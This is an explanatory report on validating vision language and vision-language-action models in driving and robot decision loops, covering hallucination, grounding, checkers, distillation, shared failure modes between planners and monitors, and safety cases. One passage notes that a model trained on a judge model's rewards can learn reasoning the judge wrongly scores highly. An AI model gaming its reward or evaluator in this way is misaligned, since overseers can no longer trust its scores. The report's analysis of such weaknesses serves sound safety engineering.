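# Validating vision language models in driving and robot decision loops

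## Basic concepts: the models, the decision loop and validation

A vision language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text, such as a description of a street, an answer to a question about it, or a plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and also outputs movements, such as a path for a car or commands for a robot arm. Companies and university groups are putting both into machines that move among people. Validation means gathering evidence that such a machine is safe enough for a stated use.

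Driving software has traditionally been a pipeline in which separate modules detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a trajectory, with hand-written rules connecting the modules (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*). The rules fail in unusual scenes, and detection errors carry through into planning. Networks that turn camera images directly into steering remove the connections between modules, but engineers can see little of why these networks act as they do, and nobody can instruct them in words. Adding language is meant to fix both problems. It also brings in general knowledge from web text and pictures, such as what a police uniform looks like or that wine glasses break.

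### How the models turn pictures into words and movements

A VLM processes text and images as tokens, which are small units represented as lists of numbers. A text token is a word or part of a word. A vision encoder cuts an image into square patches and converts them into tokens. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's driving VLA of the same name, gives the example of an image of 448 by 280 pixels. Patches 14 pixels wide form a grid of 32 by 20, which the encoder halves in each direction, leaving 160 tokens. If those tokens lose a detail, such as the angle of a distant hand, the rest of the model cannot recover it from that image.

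The image tokens and the prompt go into a language model, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. For an input x and an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor depends on the image and on the words already produced. Once the model has begun an answer with "The light is green", it uses those words as input for the rest of the answer, even if the light is red. The procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the image.

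A VLA starts from the same inputs. Alpamayo-R1 takes camera images and the car's recent motion and generates a short piece of reasoning in text. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It refines random noise in steps (a method called flow matching) into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Standard equations of vehicle motion turn these into positions and headings for roughly the next six seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses the VLM's stored internal values for the whole sequence, including the images, at every layer. The written reasoning is therefore one of several influences on the path. Other driving VLAs in the survey by Hu and colleagues output a phrase such as "turn left", choose from a set of candidate paths, or set steering, throttle and brake directly.

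The robot decision loop is similar. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household-robot VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Given "put away the dishes", the model first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then a chunk of target positions for the arms and grippers, at 50 per second. The movement step receives the subtask and the camera images but not the original instruction, so if the subtask is wrong, no later step can check it against what the person asked for. Simple controllers follow the targets, with no added trajectory planning or collision detection.

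### Once round the decision loop

A self-driving car and a robot both repeat a cycle of sensing, interpreting, planning, acting and observing the result. For example, a car may approach a junction where the light is green but a police officer stands in the road with a raised palm. The system receives camera images and the car's speed. Interpretation is the hard part here, because the system must recognise that the person is a police officer, that the gesture means stop, that it applies to the car's lane and that it overrides the light. The system then plans to stop before reaching the officer, and the car brakes. New images arrive, and if the officer is now waving the car through, the system needs a new plan.

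*When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites cases of automated vehicles driving through emergency scenes and ignoring police gestures on real roads. It also cites an independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, according to which some commercial robotaxis now respond to traffic police. Bossen (2025) tested the VLMs available at the time on such gestures in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* and found none reliable enough to trust.

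A robot told to clear a table observes the scene through its cameras and joint sensors. It must work out which objects to clear (the plate, but probably not the phone) and whether the glass is still half full. It then plans a step, moves, and checks whether the plate has left the table. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a system in which a VLM breaks the task into steps and judges when each has succeeded, while a VLA moves the arm. If the VLM wrongly judges that a step has succeeded, the robot moves on to the next one with the plate still on the table.

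The frequency of the decision loop matters for safety because it limits how long a mistake runs before new evidence can correct it. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds from input to path on a test vehicle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer robot model in which the VLA predicts a short run of actions and often executes only part of it before taking in new images. Interpretation can be slower than movement, though. In π0.5, the subtask changes less often than the arm commands, so one misreading of the table can affect many movements.

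### Terms for errors and evidence

Hallucination is output that the input does not support, and it includes both invention and omission. A car's VLM invents when it reports a mannequin in a shop window as an officer, and omits when it describes the junction but leaves out the officer. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) point out in *BetterCheck* that an invented road user makes the car slow down unnecessarily, whereas a missed pedestrian can lead to disaster. Unnecessary hard braking can also cause harm if another vehicle is close behind. The robot may close its gripper on air when its VLM invents a cup, or knock a cup to the floor when its VLM misses it.

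Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on what the sensors show rather than on habits learned from text. A model asked whether the driver should turn on the headlights may say yes because that is the usual answer. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, test for grounding by asking the same question with the road image and with a blank one. They also add artificial fog, rain or snow to a clear scene and see whether the answer changes. The six open models they tested, all fairly small, gave confident driving decisions even with no picture. An ungrounded answer can still be correct, so a good accuracy score does not show that a model is grounded.

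Stated reasoning is the text a model produces to explain its action, such as "stop, because the officer in the lane is signalling". Researchers also call it chain of thought, and NVIDIA calls its own version chain of causation. In its training data, NVIDIA tied each explanation to a decision from a fixed list and to causes visible before the decision, after finding that older datasets contained reasons such as "sunny weather".

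The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For a robotaxi, that might be mapped city streets in daylight at speeds below 50 km/h. For the robot, it might be one canteen with plastic tableware. Someone has to decide whether the robotaxi's ODD includes junctions controlled by police. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as the car entering one of those junctions while cross traffic is moving. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robotaxi, it might include the claim that the car will obey traffic officers everywhere in its ODD.

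Open-loop tests compare a model's outputs with a recording. Engineers might replay a drive in which a human stopped for an officer and measure how far the model's path departs from the human's. The recording doesn't respond to the model's outputs, so if the model would have crept forward, the test can't show what would have happened next. In closed-loop tests, the outputs do change what happens next, in a simulator, on a track or on the road. The two kinds of test can give quite different results. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) scored robot instructions partly by an open-loop measure, the difference between the model's gripper commands and those in expert recordings. Within a task, this measure's correlation with success in closed-loop simulation was 0.54, which is high enough to help rank instructions but leaves about 70% of the variation in success unexplained.

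### Why a VLM is harder to validate than a detector

A conventional object detector such as YOLO takes an image and returns boxes, each with a score and a class from a fixed list. Engineers can label a set of test images and count, for each class, how many objects the detector missed and how many it reported that weren't there. These tests can't prove the detector is safe, because nobody can list every image it might encounter, but engineers do know every class it can output, and its task never changes. The fixed list also limits what the detector can describe. For example, it labels an officer with a raised palm only as "person" and doesn't report the gesture.

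A VLM also has no fixed list of correct outputs. "An officer is stopping traffic", "police ahead, halt" and "do not enter yet" may all be right, and a fluent sentence may be right about the officer but wrong about the lane. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) describe a repeatable way to score such answers. They gave three VLMs a list of seven kinds of object and eight rules, asked for a comma-separated list in reply, and used a dictionary of synonyms to match the replies to labels that two people had made for 1,000 daytime images from Boston. This works, but largely because it limits the VLM to a detector's task of naming the objects in view. The rules exclude people on the pavement, so a child about to step off the kerb does not affect the score, and an officer in the road counts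 as a pedestrian regardless of any hand signal.

The wording of the instruction is another input, and small changes to it can greatly affect the result. Watts and Cui ran π0.5 in simulation and found that it succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". It is hard to guess which phrases will fail. "Fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. These are extreme cases, because Watts and Cui were searching for such differences. Stable results across wordings are not always a good sign either. Watts and Cui cite earlier work on the same family of tasks in which nonsense instructions did no harm because the robot replayed a memorised movement. The driving models that Gangisetty and colleagues tested were stable when a question was paraphrased but did little better than chance when it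 was negated. Car engineers can write the prompt themselves and freeze it, whereas a household robot has to work with whatever its owner says.

The same prompt and image can also give different answers, because the software often draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Always taking the most likely token should prevent this, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that hosted models vary even then. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) also reports that driving planners run this way miss better paths to which the same model had given some probability. A test therefore validates the model together with its settings. Rewording a prompt may well cause more variation than repeating it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined VLMs that score a robot's progress on a task. Repeating the identical call moved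 the score by a standard deviation of 0.09, and rewording the instruction moved it by 0.52, so a test that only repeats one prompt would miss most of the variation.

A VLM uses a single set of learned weights for every question, so retraining it to read police gestures can change what it does at roundabouts. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied "negative flips" in text models, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. Fixed-class image classifiers have the same problem, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes, so VLMs differ from them in degree. After an update, a detector's maker can rerun the labelled images for every class.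 No equivalent set exists for everything a VLM might be asked, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of vehicle perception, concludes that the field still lacks mature methods for assuring systems of this kind.

### Error, detection and harm

It helps to keep apart how often the model is wrong, whether something catches the error, and whether an uncaught error hurts anyone. Labelled scenes can measure how often a model overlooks a traffic officer. They cannot reveal whether a separate component would have blocked the resulting path, or whether the junction was empty at the time. For one kind of situation the three combine as

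P(harm) = P(error) × P(not caught, given an error) × P(harm, given an uncaught error)

Suppose, for illustration, that a car misreads one officer in 1,000, that its other systems fail to catch one in ten of those errors, and that one in twenty of the uncaught errors ends in a collision. The car would then have one collision per 200,000 encounters with an officer. Because the collision rate depends on all three numbers, a system whose model has a poor error rate can still be acceptable, and can even be safer than a system with a better model.

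The middle term needs the most care because it has to be measured on the model's actual errors. Darkness and rain that hide an officer from the VLM will also hide the officer from a backup that uses the same camera. If the backup misses half of those errors instead of one in ten, the figure rises to one collision in 40,000 encounters, even though the backup's average score across all driving may barely change.

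## Where the model sits and what checks its output

The harm a misread hand signal can cause depends on how the system uses the VLM's output. The VLM may supply one of many inputs to a decision, or it may generate the path that the car follows. Many developers add a checker, a separate component that accepts or blocks a proposed action before the machine carries it out. Checkers are good at catching some kinds of error but almost useless against others.

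### A slow adviser to a fast driving system

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a VLM in an advisory role. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that work side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It identifies the objects around the car and also outputs embeddings, lists of numbers that carry detail labels don't capture. The driving VLM works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. Both networks feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A Waymo presentation slide lists both embeddings and written rationales from the VLM, so the decoder may respond to information in the embeddings that does not appear in the rationales.

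Waymo illustrates the VLM's role with the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lane beside it is empty, a system that looked only for obstacles and free space would drive past. The VLM can recognise the danger and send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives a police officer's hand signals at a collision site as another example, and describes the VLM's outputs as "hints".

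Waymo also states there that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. A VLM might describe a cyclist correctly but be unable to locate them to within half a metre. The fast part of the system therefore does the moment-to-moment driving. According to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026), Waymo's own chip lets the car make decisions "within milliseconds". Waymo gives no response time for the VLM in either post. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it would travel 28 metres while waiting two seconds for a hint from the VLM. That delay is acceptable when the hint is about a fire visible from 200 metres away, but too long when a child runs out between parked cars.

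Using the VLM as an adviser limits the damage from false reports more than the damage from missed signals. If the VLM reports a fire that isn't there, the car makes a detour or an unnecessary turn, but the fast system still steers around obstacles. If the VLM misses an officer's signal, the car has to rely on the fast system to interpret the gesture, and Waymo added the VLM because such scenes lie far outside the usual training data.

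Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the whole system but weak evidence about the VLM, because scenes such as burning vehicles and officers directing traffic are rare. A VLM that misread half of them might hardly change the number of crashes.

### Large teachers and small students

Large models are hard to run quickly enough inside a car, so several developers use distillation. They train a big model, the teacher, which runs in a data centre. They then train a much smaller student to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and only the student goes into the car. For a recorded scene with a traffic officer, the teacher might produce a path that stops short of the junction. Training adjusts the student until its path comes close to the teacher's. NVIDIA (2026) describes two ways of doing this with its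 Alpamayo models, in which the student either copies the teacher's outputs or matches its internal values.

NVIDIA's biggest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. With seven cameras, its memory use peaked at about 76 gigabytes, more than the 64 gigabytes in NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor car computer. Waymo adapts one foundation model into a Driver, a Simulator that generates test scenes, and a Critic that looks for poor driving. These teacher models are also too big to run in the vehicle, and Waymo distils each into a smaller model. The onboard Driver mirrors the foundation model's structure, so a small version of the VLM presumably runs in Waymo's cars.

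Distillation complicates testing. Let T be the teacher's path in some scene, S the student's path and C a correct one. For any ordinary measure of distance d between paths,

d(S, C) ≤ d(S, T) + d(T, C)

Comparing the student with the teacher measures only d(S, T), the difference between their outputs. If the teacher fails to stop for a traffic officer, a student that copies it perfectly makes the same mistake and scores zero error. The comparison can therefore show what the student lost when the model was made smaller, but not what the teacher never learned. NVIDIA recommends its large models for this kind of grading, with the teacher supplying reference paths and reasoning for smaller onboard models.

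Good results for the teacher model don't necessarily carry over to the student model, because the student may lack the capacity to interpret a gesture that the teacher interprets well. Whoever validates the car has to test the student itself, on the computer that will run it on the road.

In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a VLA with 2 billion parameters that is small enough to run in the car without this step (NVIDIA, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*, 2026). It takes the same kinds of input as Alpamayo-R1, plus navigation instructions, and produces a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds on Thor. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. If each run starts when the last one ends, the model produces five or six paths a second. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the onboard software of Plus, a self-driving truck company, makes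 20 decisions a second and is regularly updated from the company's cloud models, again through distillation.

Going by these figures, Waymo's remark about slow VLMs seems to apply mainly to large ones. Alpamayo 2 Edge also saves time by writing out its reasoning only when necessary. But the model itself has to classify scenes as routine or not, so if it misclassifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, it may skip the reasoning that could have corrected the mistake. NVIDIA reports that extra training in a closed-loop simulator improved the model's driving by 48.9% over the best version without it, but this relative gain doesn't show how often the model still fails.

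### A learned planner beside a classical one

NVIDIA sells carmakers a driving package called DRIVE AV, in which a learned model proposes the path itself. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network, trained as a whole from sensor input to driving output, does the core driving, while a classical stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. In its product description, NVIDIA places Alpamayo in the end-to-end part and calls the classical part a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

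A mistake in the model's path is more dangerous than a bad hint because the car can follow that path directly. If Alpamayo plans a path a metre too far to the right for the next three seconds, only the classical stack or a person can stop the car from following it.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) covers a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous driving software. The AI stack and the classical stack each planned a path, and the car took whichever was safer and more comfortable, which Tariq said was usually the AI's. This is a second-hand account, and NVIDIA's own descriptions don't give the rule for choosing. The rule matters because a classical stack with a veto would reject any path that failed a safety test, however smooth, while a car that compared the paths by score might still take that path if the engineers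 had given comfort enough weight.

For robotaxis, NVIDIA places the end-to-end model inside a safety system called Halos. NVIDIA describes its guardrails as rule-based and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. They include automatic emergency braking, blind-spot monitoring and collision warnings. In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA said its software also contains tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors or corruption, and compared them to the error correction in computer memory. Such monitors are well suited to catching damaged calculations, but they may not catch a model that misreads the officer, because its calculations may all be correct.

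In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with DRIVE AV, the driver is an additional check. The car has Level 2 driver assistance, so a person must supervise it at all times and can brake if they see the officer. Within its ODD, a Level 4 robotaxi drives without a person supervising it, so moving the same model from the CLA to a robotaxi removes this safeguard even if the software stays the same.

### Which cars run such a model on the road

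It is hard to find out which cars on sale have a VLM or VLA on board, partly because "end-to-end" and "VLA" are not synonyms. An end-to-end network can turn camera images into a path without a language model.

NVIDIA's statements make it hard to tell whether the CLA runs Alpamayo. In January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang announced that the CLA would be the first passenger car featuring Alpamayo, according to NVIDIA. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes him describing Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". By August, however, NVIDIA was listing "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" among common mistakes about the product. It said that the published models were teacher models for use in the cloud, and that it expected the first production vehicles with distilled versions around late 2026 or early 2027.

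These statements are consistent if the CLA was always meant to carry a model distilled from Alpamayo, but that doesn't establish that the cars already sold have one. The hardware is another reason to doubt it, since RoboHorizon reports that the demonstration car ran on a DRIVE AGX Orin chip, whereas NVIDIA names Thor as the target for distilled Alpamayo models. The safest reading is that the CLA runs an end-to-end network on board, and that Alpamayo may so far have been used only in development.

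XPeng and Li Auto, two Chinese carmakers, both announced VLAs for their cars in 2025. The announcements don't establish how much of the driving the VLA does in any car now on sale, or whether it produces text while driving. NVIDIA names both companies as partners for its DRIVE hardware, but warns against assuming that the partners it lists use Alpamayo.

What a regulator or safety engineer needs to test depends on whether the VLM runs in the car. If it only labelled the training data, its mistakes affect driving through the weights of the model trained on those labels, and checking the VLM's answers during a drive won't reveal them. If it runs on board, its response time, prompt and random sampling of words affect how the car drives, so the tests need to cover them.

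### Robots that receive a plan and robots that the model moves

Robot builders use the models at two levels. In the older arrangement, a language model or VLM picks the steps, and separate routines called skills carry them out. Each skill handles one kind of action, such as opening a drawer or grasping a cup. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to SayCan, which used a language model as a high-level planner. In related systems, the model wrote a short robot program or produced a map of penalties to guide the arm's motion.

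In this arrangement the model receives an instruction, often with images, and returns the name of a skill from a fixed list. It can take a second or more to choose, because the robot needs several seconds to carry out each skill. The usual harm is that the robot correctly carries out the wrong action, such as loading a phone into the dishwasher with the plates. Because the list is fixed, engineers can test each skill separately and give it its own limits on speed and force. But they can't test every order in which the model might call the skills, or every object it might use them on.

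In the newer arrangement, a VLA uses images, the instruction and usually the joint positions to command the arm directly, many times a second. Li and colleagues describe how RT-2, an influential model from 2023, turned movements into tokens and generated them one after another, like words. This method gets slower as the robot gains joints because each command needs more tokens. Models such as π0.5 avoid the problem by refining a whole set of movements at once.

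Both kinds of VLA can output movements in chunks, and Li and colleagues call the time until the model processes new images a visual "blind spot". π0.5 uses 50 targets a second, so a robot that executes 25 targets before processing new images moves for half a second without them. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 25 centimetres, which is far enough to reach a child's fingers that were not near the plate when the chunk began. A checker that inspects each chunk only at the start would miss this, so a sensor has to keep measuring distance or contact force while the arm moves.

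Driving models and robot models are also becoming less distinct. In December, NVIDIA (2026) published a method for using Alpamayo to guide robots through complex spaces based on their task and surroundings.

### How a checker tests a proposed motion

A checker first works out what would happen if the machine carried out the proposal. For a car, it places an outline of the car at each planned position and compares it with the predicted positions of other road users at the same moment. It then tests whether any outlines overlap, whether the tyres and brakes can deliver the motion, and whether the car would cross a solid line, run a red light or exceed the speed limit.

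The physical test can be very simple. A car at speed v on a curve of curvature κ needs a sideways acceleration of

a = v² × κ

At 15 metres a second (54 km/h) on a curve with a radius of 20 metres, the curvature κ is 0.05 per metre and the lateral acceleration a is 11.25 m/s². Ordinary tyres can't provide that even on a dry road, so the checker rejects the path regardless of why the model chose it.

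After the tests, the checker accepts, modifies or replaces the path. For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres a second with a parked car 25 metres ahead. The model's path would carry the centre of the moving car past the parked car's side at a distance of 60 centimetres. The moving car is 1.9 metres wide, so it extends 95 centimetres from its centre and would hit the parked car, overlapping it by 35 centimetres. If the path has one position for every tenth of a second, the checker can find the overlap at about the 25th position, while the crash is still two and a half seconds away.

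A checker is useful only if it rejects a path while a safe alternative still exists. Here it could shift the path 85 centimetres to the left, which leaves a gap of half a metre, or stop the car if an oncoming car is in the way. Braking from 10 m/s at a moderate 4 m/s² takes 12.5 metres, half the distance available. If the parked car had come into view only 10 metres ahead, stopping in time would require braking at 5 m/s², or harder after any delay.

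Waymo describes a separate, AI-based validation layer that checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against hard physical limits and traffic laws, and stops any that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", whereas NVIDIA's guardrails are rule-based. Engineers can analyse rules line by line, but rules cover only the situations that somebody thought of. A learned checker may cover more, but it needs validating in much the same way as the planner.

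Even a purely rule-based checker usually depends on learned perception. The overlap test works on a list of objects produced by a neural network, so if the parked car isn't on the list, the test won't check for overlap with it.

For a robot arm, engineers can put a constraint layer between the VLA and the motors. The simplest kind caps joint angles, speed and force. A more refined kind, known as a control barrier function, slows the arm as it approaches an obstacle. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin, and let v be the speed of approach. The layer requires

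v ≤ α × h

where α is a constant that engineers choose. With α at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 40 centimetres a second when h is 20 centimetres, at 10 when h is 5, and not at all when h is zero. If the VLA commands 30 centimetres a second, the layer leaves the command alone at the first distance and reduces it to 10 at the second. In general, it picks the permitted command closest to the one the VLA asked for. When the measurements are accurate and the motors obey, the arm never enters the margin. π0.5 has no added collision detection, so its users would have to supply a layer like this themselves.

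A car's constraint layer can usually forbid all contact, but a robot arm's layer has to allow contact with the object the arm is picking up. The VLA or VLM chooses that object, so if it chooses a phone instead of the intended plate, the layer lets the gripper close on the phone.

### Why the officer's signal gets past the checker

At the same junction, the light is green and a police officer is holding up a palm, but this time the officer stands three metres to the side of the car's lane. The VLM misses the officer's signal, and the planner proposes to drive straight across at 30 km/h.

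The checker finds no overlap between the car and the officer. The motion is gentle enough to pass the physical test, and the plan passes the traffic rules because the light is green and the speed is legal. The crossing traffic is stopped at a red light, and the checker predicts that it will stay there. But the officer has stopped the car to wave that traffic through, so the checker makes the same mistake as the plan and wrongly approves it.

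Emergency braking may still prevent a crash once the other cars start to move, but by then the car is inside the junction, perhaps in front of the ambulance the officer was clearing the way for. Running two planners doesn't help if neither recognizes the gesture, since both will propose to cross and there will be no disagreement to detect.

Waymo's example of a burning vehicle has the same structure. The company says it needs the VLM because the space and the lanes may be clear. A geometric check on the resulting path would not flag driving past the flames.

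Engineers could add a rule that an officer's signal overrides the traffic light, but the checker could apply it only if some component recognized that the officer was telling this lane to stop. If the planner's own VLM did that, the checker would repeat the VLM's mistake. A cruder rule could stop the car whenever a person stands in the middle of a junction. The car would then stop for the raised palm, but it would also stay stopped when the officer waved it on, and at an accident it could block the junction and delay the ambulance.

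A separate network trained only to read traffic gestures would be better than either rule, but it would have to read gestures accurately in the scenes that the VLM gets wrong. Waymo's validation layer may already do something like this, since it uses AI reasoning. Waymo gives no figures in its two posts for how often the layer blocks a path or how many misread scenes it catches.

Robots have the same weakness. A constraint layer stops the arm from hitting the table, but not from throwing away a letter that someone wanted to keep. A limit on how far the gripper may tilt a glass can prevent a spill, but only if the system has detected that the glass is half full.

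### What the checker shares with the planner

A checker is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from the planner's. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the company's checks as independent. In its safety report for autonomous vehicles, NVIDIA is more specific and calls for diversity and redundancy in computing hardware, sensors and software. Diversity should also extend to training data and the underlying base model.

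Sensors are the easiest of these to inspect, and a shared camera is the obvious weakness. Waymo's fast system also has lidar and radar, so it can find a parked car in the dark when the VLM's camera images show almost nothing. The extra sensors help much less with the officer, because knowing exactly where a hand is doesn't reveal what the gesture means. For factories and warehouses, NVIDIA describes a robot safety design that adds external cameras around the worksite. A ceiling camera can see the person behind the shelf when the robot's own camera can't.

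According to RoboHorizon, both stacks in the CLA demonstration ran on a single chip. A fault in that chip could disable both the planner and its backup unless the system isolates them from each other. The operating system in Halos aims to provide this isolation and meets the strictest automotive integrity level. That rating covers faults in the computing platform and does not assess whether the model correctly interprets a gesture such as a raised palm.

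Separately built models can have the same weaknesses if they learned from the same data. If two models trained on the same million drives and only a handful included a traffic officer, both will probably be weak at interpreting an officer's signals. In robotics, for example, Octo and OpenVLA are separate models with different designs, but Li and colleagues report that both learned from the Open X-Embodiment collection, which pools demonstrations from 21 institutions. Using one to check the other would reveal little about how either handles objects or situations missing from that collection.

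Four of the seven robot models compared in the same survey, OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and SpatialVLA, use versions of the same vision encoder, SigLIP. If SigLIP encodes full and empty glasses too similarly, a VLA and a VLM-based checker built on it could both treat a full glass as empty.

In Waymo's design, the world decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so an error in the decoder could affect both the plan and the evidence used to judge it, even though the company calls its validation layer separate and independent. Waymo also warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework", yet the Driver, the Critic and the Simulator all come from the same foundation model. If that model misinterprets an officer's rare gesture, the Simulator may fail to generate the gesture properly and the Critic may fail to flag the Driver's mistake. Driving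 on real roads remains an outside check because real officers' gestures don't depend on Waymo's model.

NVIDIA used AlpaJudge, its model for judging the quality of written reasoning, to evaluate reasoning, select training examples for Alpamayo 2 Edge and provide rewards during training. A model trained on a judge's rewards can learn to produce reasoning that the judge mistakenly scores highly, so a high score from that judge afterwards is weaker evidence than the same score from people who took no part in the training.

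A partly shared checker still has some value. The check on the parked car works if lidar detects the car, whatever the VLM outputs.

### The case for a single learned planner

Some companies want one network to do everything from processing raw sensor data to steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) includes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi in this group and reports that they describe their systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. NVIDIA makes a similar case for the end-to-end part of DRIVE AV, saying that such models "interpret traffic holistically" and learn humanlike decisions from large amounts of real and synthetic driving. Huang says Alpamayo takes in sensor data, operates the steering, brakes and accelerator, and reasons about what it is about to do.

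The technical argument for this is that every boundary between modules loses information, as when a detector passes on the officer only as a "person". A single network can learn to pass on whatever matters. Waymo accepts much of this argument. It moved from many specialised models to a few large ones because the specialised models became impossible to maintain, and it prefers to learn from data what is relevant rather than rely on what it calls "brittle human priors". It also passes embeddings between the parts of its foundation model and trains those parts together.

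Waymo objects only to pure end-to-end systems, in which nothing checks the network's output before the car acts on it. It argues that people can't easily see how such a network reaches its decisions, so failures are hard to understand. Waymo's own model also outputs objects and road layouts in a form that other software can inspect, and the validation layer can stop a bad plan. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates.

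Waymo's judgement deserves weight because the company has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But its August post included no results from those trials, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. As Axios points out, the safety standards that Waymo wants for the whole industry would benefit Waymo because of its long head start. The label "end-to-end" describes how a company built its planner, so a rival's "end-to-end" car may still have a checker, such as automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA advertises training from camera to controls but still runs a classical stack alongside the trained model.

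Learned planners still propose paths that break physical limits or end in collisions. An outside check can catch many of these with little computation, which is the best reason to side with Waymo on the validation layer. The officer's hand signal is a harder case. Either a single network or Waymo's VLM may miss it, and a check on geometry and traffic lights will then approve the path. Avoiding this error requires a planner that reads the signal correctly or a second reader that makes different mistakes.

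## The safety case and the standards behind it

A carmaker that puts a VLM and a checker into its cars has to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own directors that the combination is safe enough. Test results alone can't do this, so its engineers write a safety case explaining how those results bear on the risk to people on the road. Several standards guide them, but each is hard to apply to an open-ended model for a different reason.

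### The parts of the argument

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as specific to a particular application in a specified environment. A safety case for robotaxis in Phoenix therefore doesn't cover robotaxis in Oslo.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The root is the top claim, for instance that the car handles roadworks with acceptable safety. Context notes beside it give the conditions under which the claim should hold. A strategy describes how the claim divides into sub-claims, perhaps one for each hazard. The sub-claims divide again until each one rests on evidence, such as a test report.

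If the strategy leaves out a hazard, every sub-claim can be true while the top claim is false. Evidence can also be sound but come from the wrong conditions, such as dry roads when the claim covers rain. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method includes such doubts in the case as "defeaters", according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might be wrong. Engineers can answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, or record it as unresolved so that whoever approves the car can judge it.

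### A small case for temporary road signs

Suppose a car has a fast driving system and a VLM that advises it about temporary signs at roadworks, such as "left lane closed" or a 30 km/h limit on a trailer. The safety case's top claim is that the car responds to these signs with acceptable safety. The context limits this claim to main roads in one country, in daylight, at up to 80 km/h, with one frozen version of the VLM and its prompt. The VLM's advice can only lower the car's speed or rule out a lane. The strategy is to argue separately about wrong or missing advice, advice about signs that aren't there, and late advice.

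| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM reads signs correctly and links each one to the right lane | Labelled photographs of roadworks; drives past real signs on a test track | Contractors make their own signs; the VLM's training data may include the photographs |
| Advice about a sign that isn't there doesn't cause dangerous braking | Analysis of the limit on braking; track tests with a car behind | Real traffic follows more closely than the test car did |
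| Advice arrives in time for moderate braking | Timing logs from the onboard computer | A long answer or an overheated chip takes longer than anything in the logs |

Timing deserves its own sub-claim because a correct reading can be useless if it arrives late. At 80 km/h the car covers 22 metres a second. If the VLM can read a sign from 80 metres away and takes two seconds to answer, the car has about 36 metres left to slow to 30 km/h. That requires braking at about 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. If the answer takes 0.2 seconds, braking at 2.8 m/s² is enough.

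To address a defeater such as the doubt about home-made signs, engineers could photograph a few hundred of these signs and test the VLM on them. They could also limit the claim to motorways, if the road authority there approves every sign, or leave the doubt in the safety case for the approver to see.

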